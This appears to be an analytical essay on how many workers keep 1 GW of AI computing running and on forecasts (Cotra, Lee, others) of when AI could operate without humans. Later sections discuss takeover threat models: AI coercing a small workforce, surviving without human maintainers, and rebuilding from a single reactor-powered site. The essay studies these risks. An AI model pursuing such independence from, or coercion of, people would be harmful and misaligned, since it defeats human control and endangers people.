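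Data centers did not have the surge in outages that was expected. About one in 20 had a pandemic-related outage in the first months, and some sites shut down temporarily. 451 Research (2020) reviewed the earnings reports of seven large US companies in May 2020 and found no reported disruption to their facilities, which had about 8,500 MW of computing capacity in total. In *The pandemic's impact on digital infrastructure*, Lawrence (2021) reported that about 4 percent of operators had a COVID-related outage in the 12 months to April 2021. The overall number of outages was about normal or slightly low.

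Outages fell partly because many start during maintenance and upgrades, and operators had postponed a lot of both. Some businesses were also less active. The drop fits the expectation that leaving equipment alone reduces outages for a while, but it can't show how long the benefit lasts. Operators had begun restarting delayed projects by mid-2020, so few sites went a full year without the postponed work.

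The data centers still depended on visitors. In the 2021 survey, 68 percent of operators reported disruption because workers or visitors couldn't travel to the site, and 79 percent reported trouble getting parts or materials.

Operators responded partly by planning for more spare equipment. In July 2020, 64 percent said they would make their power and cooling more resilient because of the pandemic. One major cloud company had already asked the landlords of its rented data centers to provide two spare units of critical equipment instead of one, which gives a technician more time to arrive after a failure.

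### Managers in the manholes

On July 1, 2012, Con Edison, which supplies electricity, gas and steam in and around New York City, locked out its union workers after contract talks failed. The lockout lasted until July 26. *Profiles of significant collective bargaining disputes of 2012* (Ashack, 2013) puts the number of workers locked out at 8,000, and others put it at 8,500. About 5,000 managers, retired managers, recent hires and contractors replaced them, according to *The Consolidated Edison Lockout* (Parrott, 2012), which was testimony against the lockout given to New York legislators.

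The replacements reportedly worked 12-hour shifts six days a week. If all 5,000 did so, they worked 360,000 hours a week, slightly more than 8,500 people would work in 40-hour weeks. The company therefore lacked experienced, rested workers more than it lacked hours of labor. Some of the managers had done field work, but others may have had only a short course in splicing cables or working near live lines. The Nation's *'When We Go Out, the Lights Go Out'* reports that one manager injured his head on July 2 and another burned his face on July 4.

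Con Edison told its regulator that it had suspended construction projects on the transmission system, in substations and at steam plants, along with some gas main replacement, leak surveys and leak repairs. It also stopped most meter reading. It ran only one of the usual 10 to 14 trucks that scan the streets every month for stray voltage, which can electrocute people and dogs.

Accounts of the results differ. Con Edison's *Union Contract Negotiations* describes safe and reliable service, with quick repairs during heat waves and a severe thunderstorm. Parrott cites a Brooklyn neighborhood where the company powered customers with diesel generators for a prolonged period because of transformer problems. One manager told the New York Times, "As long as nothing major happens, we can maintain the system."

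As a storm approached on July 26, the governor brokered a deal to end the lockout, and the workers needed to prepare for the storm went back immediately, according to WNYC's *Con Ed, Union Strike Deal to End Lockout*. Con Ed therefore did not have to face the storm without them.

Con Edison's reliability figures for 2012 show no obvious damage from the lockout. According to the New York State Department of Public Service's *2012 Electric Reliability Performance Report* (2013), customers outside the company's underground networks averaged 0.36 interruptions that year, excluding major storms, compared with 0.49 in 2011. But the lockout covered only 7 percent of the year, so even doubling the rate of interruptions during it would have added only about 7 percent to a typical annual total. The department also notes that maintenance and investment decisions can take several years to affect how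 often the power fails, while staffing affects how quickly it is restored.

### One shift at Chornobyl

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Chornobyl (Chernobyl) nuclear site on February 24, 2022, and the shift that had started work the day before could not go home. About 210 people, including guards, did work that several shifts would normally share.

By day 13, the site had stopped handling nuclear material, according to *Update 15* (2022) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency. After nearly three weeks, the staff had stopped repairing and maintaining safety equipment, partly because they were physically and mentally exhausted (IAEA's *Update 20* (2022)). Most of the technical staff left after nearly four weeks, when colleagues from the nearby city of Slavutych replaced them, but thirteen declined to leave. The new shift had two supervisors instead of one,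 so that a backup was available (IAEA's *Update 28* (2022)).

The exhausted staff at Chornobyl would have had far more to do if its reactors had been running or had recently stopped. The last reactor shut down in 2000, and the spent fuel had cooled so much that the water around it could remove the heat without electricity. When the site lost all outside power for four days, backup diesel generators ran until a crew from the grid company repaired a line.

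Optional operations stopped first, then repairs, while people kept watching the site throughout. A crew without relief stopped repairs in less than three weeks, even though it was no smaller than before.

### Four years at Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, has six reactors of 950 MW each. Russian forces have controlled it since March 4, 2022. It had roughly 11,000 staff before the war. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the number more than halved in two years, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

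Cuts were deepest in work that could be postponed. In September 2023 the Zaporizhzhia plant had about a third of its prewar maintenance staff, according to Dalton (2023), in *IAEA Warns Over 'Considerable Reduction' In Maintenance Staff At Zaporizhzhia*. Its training center had 119 of its 260 instructors left, and its fire brigade had already shrunk from 150 people to 80 in 2022, according to MIA, a Macedonian news agency.

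The control rooms were better staffed. IAEA inspectors who visited them in mid-2025 found at least three authorized people for each reactor, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025). That is at least 18 people on duty across the six reactors. Covering every shift at that level takes about 90 employees, a tiny part of even the reduced workforce.

Those 90 could not look after the plant alone. That same summer, a pump failed at one of the wells that supply cooling water, and workers replaced it within a week. Annual maintenance on all the emergency diesel generators was late because spare parts were slow to arrive. On July 4 the plant lost all outside power for the ninth time in the war. The available generators started automatically and ran for almost four hours until the power line came back.

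By September 2024 the plant had released no radioactive material above legal limits and had suffered no fuel damage, according to the IAEA. But all six reactors were in cold shutdown by then and had produced no electricity since September 2022. A reactor in cold shutdown makes very little heat, and much of its equipment is idle. The plant is evidence that a much smaller workforce can keep shut reactors safe for years under bad conditions, but not that it could keep them generating electricity. War damage also makes it hard to tell how many of the plant's problems came from the staff cuts.

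### Data centers with no resident staff

Some data centers are designed to run with nobody on site. AOL announced one in 2011, and Lawrence noted in 2020 that edge data centers, small sites close to their users, may be unstaffed even when they provide critical services. Companies also keep servers in rented space where they have no employees, but the landlord usually has technicians there who will restart a machine or swap a part for a fee.

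Operators rarely publish how often people visit an unstaffed site, but the number can be roughly estimated. A site with 100 ordinary servers would have about three server failures a year at the rate Microsoft measured in the land-based control group for Project Natick, its undersea data center. If technicians also came every three months to change filters and check batteries and cooling, the site would get four to seven visits a year, depending on how many repairs could wait for a planned visit.

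The same approach does not scale to a large AI campus. If 5 percent of GPUs fail permanently each year, a site with 100,000 of them loses about 14 a day. Its owner would have to either leave most of the failed GPUs in place between visits or keep permanent staff on site.

### A crew for this week and a crew for years

A site can run for a short time with only enough people to watch the equipment, respond to faults and make urgent repairs, but running it for years also takes people to service equipment before it fails, replace what wears out and train new staff. In May 2023, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had enough essential staff for its reduced operations, but that its shortage of maintenance workers was not sustainable, according to NucNet's *Staffing situation could affect safety, says IAEA head*.

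The length of the shortage matters because a maintenance backlog can take much longer to clear than to build up. Suppose a site's full maintenance crew can do 10 percent more work than the site normally needs. If all maintenance stopped for four weeks, the crew would need 40 weeks to catch up. If the site instead ran for three years with a third of the necessary maintenance, it would build up two years' worth of work, which the full crew would need 20 years to clear. Real backlogs are smaller, because crews don't have to make up every missed inspection, but neglected equipment can also need bigger repairs.

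A few dozen of the several hundred workers at a 1,000 MW AI campus could probably keep most of its capacity running for a month. They would need at least two qualified people on every shift, plus guards and some technicians for urgent faults. With no GPU repairs, the campus would lose about 0.4 percent of its GPUs in that month, and about 3 percent of its eight-GPU servers would have at least one dead GPU. After a year, about a third of the servers would have at least one, and the pumps, batteries and breakers would have missed a year of servicing.

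None of these cases comes close to a month with no people anywhere. Caterers and facilities workers supplied NYISO's operators, a grid crew restored Chornobyl's power line, and Con Edison had thousands of experienced workers ready to return when the weather worsened. Even during the Enercon satellite outage, technicians could still drive to the wind turbines.

Most of the cases also ended, or researchers stopped tracking them, before deferred maintenance had time to do much harm. If a data center skipped a pump's service in April 2020 and the pump failed in 2022, the Uptime Institute's survey in the spring of 2021 would not have recorded the failure, and the operator might never have connected it to the skipped service.

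## Estimates of when AI computing could run without people

About 700 to 800 people probably keep 1 GW of AI computing running, counting a share of the workers at power plants, in grid control rooms and on repair crews. Forecasts of when machines could replace all of them range from a few years to never. Forecasters disagree about how fast robots will improve and how much of the economy the machines would have to run.

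### The people behind 1 GW

A simple formula gives the total:

People = *M* × (*d* + *g* ÷ *u*) + *F*

*M* is the campus's average demand in megawatts, including cooling. *d* is data-center staff per megawatt, *g* is power-plant staff per megawatt of capacity, and *u* is the plants' average output as a share of full capacity. *F* is the campus's share of grid and pipeline workers.

The table covers two ways of powering the campus. One is a combined-cycle gas plant that runs almost constantly. The other gets half its energy from about 1,430 MW of wind turbines, which average 35 percent of full capacity, and half from about 2,170 MW of solar panels, which average 23 percent, with batteries for the night.

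| Group | Basis | Gas | Wind, solar and batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 0.25 to 1.6 per MW | 250 to 1,600 | 250 to 1,600 |
| Gas plant | 25 to 40 permanent staff, plus overhaul crews averaged over the years | 30 to 50 | 0 |
| Wind, solar and batteries | 0.04 per MW for wind, about 0.02 to 0.06 for solar, and an assumed 20 to 60 people for batteries, mowing and cleaning | 0 | 125 to 245 |
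| Gas pipelines | About 0.17 percent of US long-distance pipeline staff | 50 | 0 |
| Grid control rooms | Share of certified operators | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
| Line, substation and tree crews | Share of US crews, leaving out most work on local lines | 55 to 110 | 55 to 110 |
| Total | | 390 to 1,825 | 435 to 1,970 |

The data center is the largest and least certain term in both cases. Its most likely value is about 500 people, based on doubling Abilene's planned ratio to allow for contractors. With middle values for everything else, the total is about 680 people for gas and 780 for wind, solar and batteries. Using a single large nuclear reactor with 940 staff instead would bring the total to about 1,500.

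Companies often both connect a data center to the grid and build new power plants for it, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A campus that relied entirely on its own gas plant could operate without the 60 to 125 grid workers but would still need the pipeline crews.

Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the US to use 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. At 700 to 800 people per gigawatt, they would need 14,000 to 24,000 workers. These staffing figures leave out the people who drill gas wells, make spare parts and develop AI models.

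### What would stop first

Suppose everyone left the data center, the power plants, the control rooms and the repair depots at the same moment. With today's software and equipment, things would probably stop in roughly this order:

| Time | What stops | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Large training runs | Something interrupts them every few hours, and automatic restarts often fail |
| Hours to days | Much of the grid | Automatic generation control uses up its reserve, and nobody starts more plants |
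| Days | Coal plants and backup generators | Nobody moves coal to the boiler or delivers diesel |
| Weeks | Most gas plants | A plant or pipeline compressor trips and nobody resets it, or chemicals run out |
| Months | Most wind turbines and many hydroelectric stations | Faults build up, and debris blocks the water |
| Months to years | Cooling and power equipment in the data center | Filters clog, batteries age and spare units run out |
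| Years | Most of the GPUs | About 5 percent fail each year |

The order of failure has little to do with how many people do each job. Grid control rooms account for at most 15 of the 700 to 800 people, yet their absence would probably break the chain first. The data center has the most staff, but its chips would outlast almost everything else. A campus that depends on the grid would probably lose power within days, while nearly all its GPUs still worked.

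Better software could prevent the earliest failures. If AI systems did everything that people now do from control rooms, the campus could run until the first fault that needed someone on site. If its own gas plant had four such faults a year, at random times, it would have a 72 percent chance of lasting a month, a 37 percent chance of lasting three months and a 2 percent chance of lasting a year. A second plant of the same size would raise those chances to 92, 60 and 4 percent, if the pipeline kept working. Spare equipment could therefore add months of unattended running, but reaching a year or more would take machines that can do repairs.

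### Cotra's case for ten years

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. By that forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing in number for centuries.

The milestone depends on what companies have automated as well as what AI can do. An AI that could run a power plant wouldn't count if people still ran all the power plants. Cotra expects AI developers, chip factories and the firms that equip them to automate quickly once AI can handle its own production, because automation would make their work faster and cheaper. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. If suppliers moved too slowly, AI companies could take over the work themselves.

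Cotra gave another reason in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk. She thinks software limits robots more than hardware does. Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, so if AI became good enough to control them, it would have many to use and a growing supply of new ones.

Cotra expects robotics to develop much as language AI did. Programmers first wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, and then companies trained general models that learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. General-purpose robots could learn mining, construction and repair in a similar way. Staffing figures are of little use for judging another path Cotra takes seriously, in which superintelligent AI does without robots and invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

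### Lee's case for fifty

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10 percent. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and Lee sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee bases the estimate partly on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the discussion, Lee saw Starship delivery robots working well on sidewalks at a university. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots.

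Self-driving cars had a similar history. According to *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026), an article in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, Ford promised in 2016 to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. By 2026, Waymo was running robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody could buy a fully self-driving car.

### Will companies automate the whole chain?

Cotra's argument about incentives is strongest inside the data center, where operators have trouble hiring and several large companies are already testing repair robots. Companies have less to gain from saving wages, though, than from avoiding delays and staff shortages. Employing 750 workers at $150,000 each would cost about $113 million a year, well under 1 percent of the tens of billions of dollars it takes to build a 1 GW AI campus.

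The incentive to automate is weaker outside the data center. Automating grid control would save little on wages, and reliability standards and reactor licenses add delays that AI companies don't face in their own buildings. The number of US line workers has grown since 2005, despite automatic switches and remote controls. A company could avoid some of these obstacles by building its own gas plant, in line with Cotra's point about taking over suppliers, but it would still rely on someone else's pipeline.

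Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Wind power already works much like this, because turbines mostly run themselves but still need repair crews. Self-sufficient AI would also have to do the remaining work, including rare tasks that no company would profit from automating. This is a serious problem for Cotra's forecast unless general-purpose robots become cheap enough to do these tasks without special development.

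### Hands, heat and software

Lee's main doubt about robot bodies concerns their hands. Human hands have dense touch sensors and fine control, so people can pick things up without crushing them.

Recent tests suggest that software is often a bigger problem than hardware, as Cotra argues. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson listed 15 household tasks for robots, such as peeling an orange. Understanding AI reports that three and a half months later, the start-up Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. The robot succeeded only 52 percent of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. But engineers had trained it by repeatedly guiding it through each task, so its hands could do the tasks when a person controlled them.

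Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reaches a similar conclusion. It identifies the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability, but that is one repeated job in a factory. No robot had yet tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case, a task closer to repair work in a crowded rack.

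Robots are quickly getting better at transferring skills to new tasks. In August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon followed with a model that could do this for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. Many repairs take longer than that, and robots still struggle to keep track of long jobs.

Hardware also limits how long humanoid robots can work. The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool, according to Understanding AI. At that rate, it could work 8 to 14 hours a day, not counting charging time. Batteries last from about 90 minutes to five hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026).

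Remotely controlled robots can help show whether repair work is limited by robots' bodies or by their AI. If current bodies were good enough, skilled people could already repair substations and wind turbines by steering robots from an office. Instead, remotely controlled robots do narrow jobs, such as stripping insulation from a wire, and a crew goes with them. Cost and poor connections may explain some of this, but better AI alone probably wouldn't enable these robots to do all the work of a repair crew.

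Dexterous hands matter less where companies can design equipment for robots, as SoftBank is doing with its racks. Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines the robots work on. Companies can build a new data center with such machines within a few years. Power lines, dams and turbines often last for decades, so replacing them with robot-friendly versions would take much longer.

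### Humanoid production in 2026

Humanoid robot production is growing very fast from a small base. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 they shipped over 38,000, according to Counterpoint Research data in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

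Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts shipments from China alone above 40,000, but that report may define humanoids more broadly.

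Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, more than 60 percent of them for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing, or about 4,000 robots in total. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes the founder of the robot manufacturer UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

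The number of robots alone may not be an obstacle to Cotra's forecast for long. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 robots to ship in 2026. If production then doubled every year, the total would pass 1 million in 2030 and reach about 100 million by the end of 2036. Ten straight doublings would be extraordinary for a large machine, and many of the early robots would have worn out by then. But published forecasts are not far from the early years of that path. TechNode reports a projection of 500,000 shipments by 2030, and Fortune reports Omdia's forecast that shipments could pass 1 million a year by the early 2030s.

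### How many robots 1 GW would need

The roughly 750 people it takes to run 1 GW work about 1.3 million hours a year. Epoch AI finds that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. If each robot worked 3,500 productive hours a year, as Turyshev assumed for robots in orbit, 1,100 to 3,800 robots could do the same work, provided they could do every task. Running 30 GW would take 34,000 to 113,000 robots, or roughly one to two years of humanoid production at the 2026 rate.

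Lee's objection about durability therefore looks more serious than any shortage of robots. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. If each robot at a 1 GW campus broke down once a week and each repair took four hours, the repairs would occupy 130 to 450 people. If each broke down twice a year, five to 17 people could do the repairs, and the robots would come close to replacing the workforce.

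Some robot faults appear only after long use. Understanding AI reports that Agility Robotics had a few robots whose legs started to fail when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been bending slightly, and after thousands of steps it began to disconnect a cable.

Robots also get stuck without breaking. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in November 2026 in which six AGIBOT humanoids worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. Four finished the shift, one couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store, and another couldn't stock the shelves. Six robots are too few to give a reliable rate, but if a third of the robots at an unattended site stopped each day and none recovered, only 6 percent would still be working after a week. In the same week as the test, two Xiaomi humanoids sorted parts in a factory for eight hours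 without a reported malfunction, though the company didn't say how many parts they sorted.

### Unwritten skills and scattered work

Lee also argues that AI may lack tacit knowledge, skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

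Tacit knowledge is probably a smaller obstacle to running equipment that already works. During Con Edison's 2012 lockout, replacements with less field experience kept New York's power on. Many power plant procedures are also written down, and AI could learn control-room work from them and from years of recorded data. It would have less material for learning field repair, because few companies record how a worker frees a seized bolt or judges the tension in a fallen wire.

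Lee also objects that essential work is scattered across the world. A robot might do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be at that mine for the last 1 percent. The same applies to people who climb poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. The grid's line crews do this kind of work.

A campus with its own power plant would depend on far fewer scattered workers, because repairs at the data center and plant happen in a few known buildings. Lee's point is therefore a much stronger objection to self-sufficient AI than to a single campus running unattended.

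### A small workforce directed by AI

Cotra and Lee also discuss a weaker milestone, in which AI makes all the decisions and people do the remaining physical work. The workers might wear cameras and earpieces so that AI could tell them what to do. Cotra suggests that thousands of people could be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee first estimates tens of millions, then allows for anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions. Lee thinks this kind of society could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

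Cotra and Lee disagree less about how many people it takes to sustain AI today. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. The 14,000 to 24,000 workers needed to run US AI data centers in late 2027 would be a tiny part of that. Nearly everyone else would be producing chips, machines, fuel and parts, or providing food, housing and medical care for the workers who produce them.

Cotra's estimate of thousands of people is already plausible for the narrower job of running existing computers for a limited time. Without upgrades, construction and most of the guards, 1 GW might need about 300 people, so 3,000 could run 10 GW while fuel and spare parts lasted. The minimum would be higher if the rest of the economy stopped, because a campus needs the whole pipeline that supplies it, with crews at every compressor station, rather than a 0.17 percent share of a pipeline company. The workers would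 also need food, as NYISO's operators did when they lived at their control centers.

Earpieces would reduce the number of experts needed more than the total number of workers, because someone would still have to cover every shift. Inexperienced workers could also get hurt, as two of Con Edison's replacement managers did.

Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI would need because a takeover becomes easier as that number falls. If AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers. The 1 GW estimate suggests that the number needed to keep some computing running for a few months is already quite low, but the number needed to replace the hardware is still enormous.

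### Why new chips take far more labor

A data center can keep running by using up existing hardware. Making new hardware requires the industries that supply its parts and materials, and most of them can't shrink enough to serve only one small customer.

If a 1 GW campus has about 500,000 GPUs and loses 5 percent of them a year, it needs only 25,000 replacements a year, a tiny order for the chip industry. But making even one advanced chip takes around a thousand steps on many specialized machines, and someone has to maintain each machine. The factory needs much of its staff whether it makes a few chips or millions, just as a small data center needs the same minimum shift crew as a larger one.

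TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees. ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print patterns on chips, has more than 40,000 and buys parts from thousands of other companies. The whole chip industry employs over 2 million people. Many of them work on chips for phones, cars and other products. Making AI chips doesn't require all of these workers, but it depends on factories and suppliers that those other products help pay for.

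Further back in the supply chain, workers mine quartz, purify silicon, and make chemicals, memory chips and circuit boards. Self-sufficient AI would also have to make transformers, turbines and robots. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, pointed out that companies have less reason to automate some of these suppliers than a chip factory. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work that hasn't been automated.

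AI systems wouldn't need chip factories immediately. A campus that started with enough spare GPUs could keep its full capacity for five years, if machines could repair everything else. AI could also run on less hardware by using smaller or more efficient models, which Cotra mentions as an early way to make more copies. That would leave years to build or restart chip production, so reliable repair robots would be an important milestone well before AI can produce its own chips.

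### Other estimates and critics

Few other writers have put a date on full self-sufficiency. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without people, including self-repair, energy supply and making its own hardware. Yamakawa concludes that getting them all could take more than a century with current technology, though human help could make it much faster. This estimate is weak evidence because the difficulty ratings came from language models.

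Other critics focus on robots. Understanding AI predicts that humanoid robots will need many years, and maybe decades, to overcome their limits in dexterity, reliability and cost. It cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 2024 that new technology rarely goes from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in under ten years. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that demonstration videos are poor evidence of progress, since a company may show one success out of 100 attempts.

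| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10 percent within 20 years, median 50 years |
| Yamakawa | All 21 survival technologies | Could take over a century |
| Understanding AI | Widely useful humanoid robots | Many years, maybe decades |

Some researchers treat independence from human workers as a condition for disaster, without estimating when AI might achieve it. The Sociable reports that the research organization RAND lists four things AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself.

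One reply is that AI would need only a single working site to rebuild from, such as a data center connected directly to a nuclear reactor. A large reactor's fuel would last long enough to help, but today's designs need a crew. Capable repair robots would make such a site far more plausible.

None of these estimates covers a campus that runs for a year on its own power plant and stored parts, with robots doing the repairs. Such a campus would not need mines or chip factories, so it should be possible earlier than self-sufficient AI, whether Cotra or Lee is closer to right.
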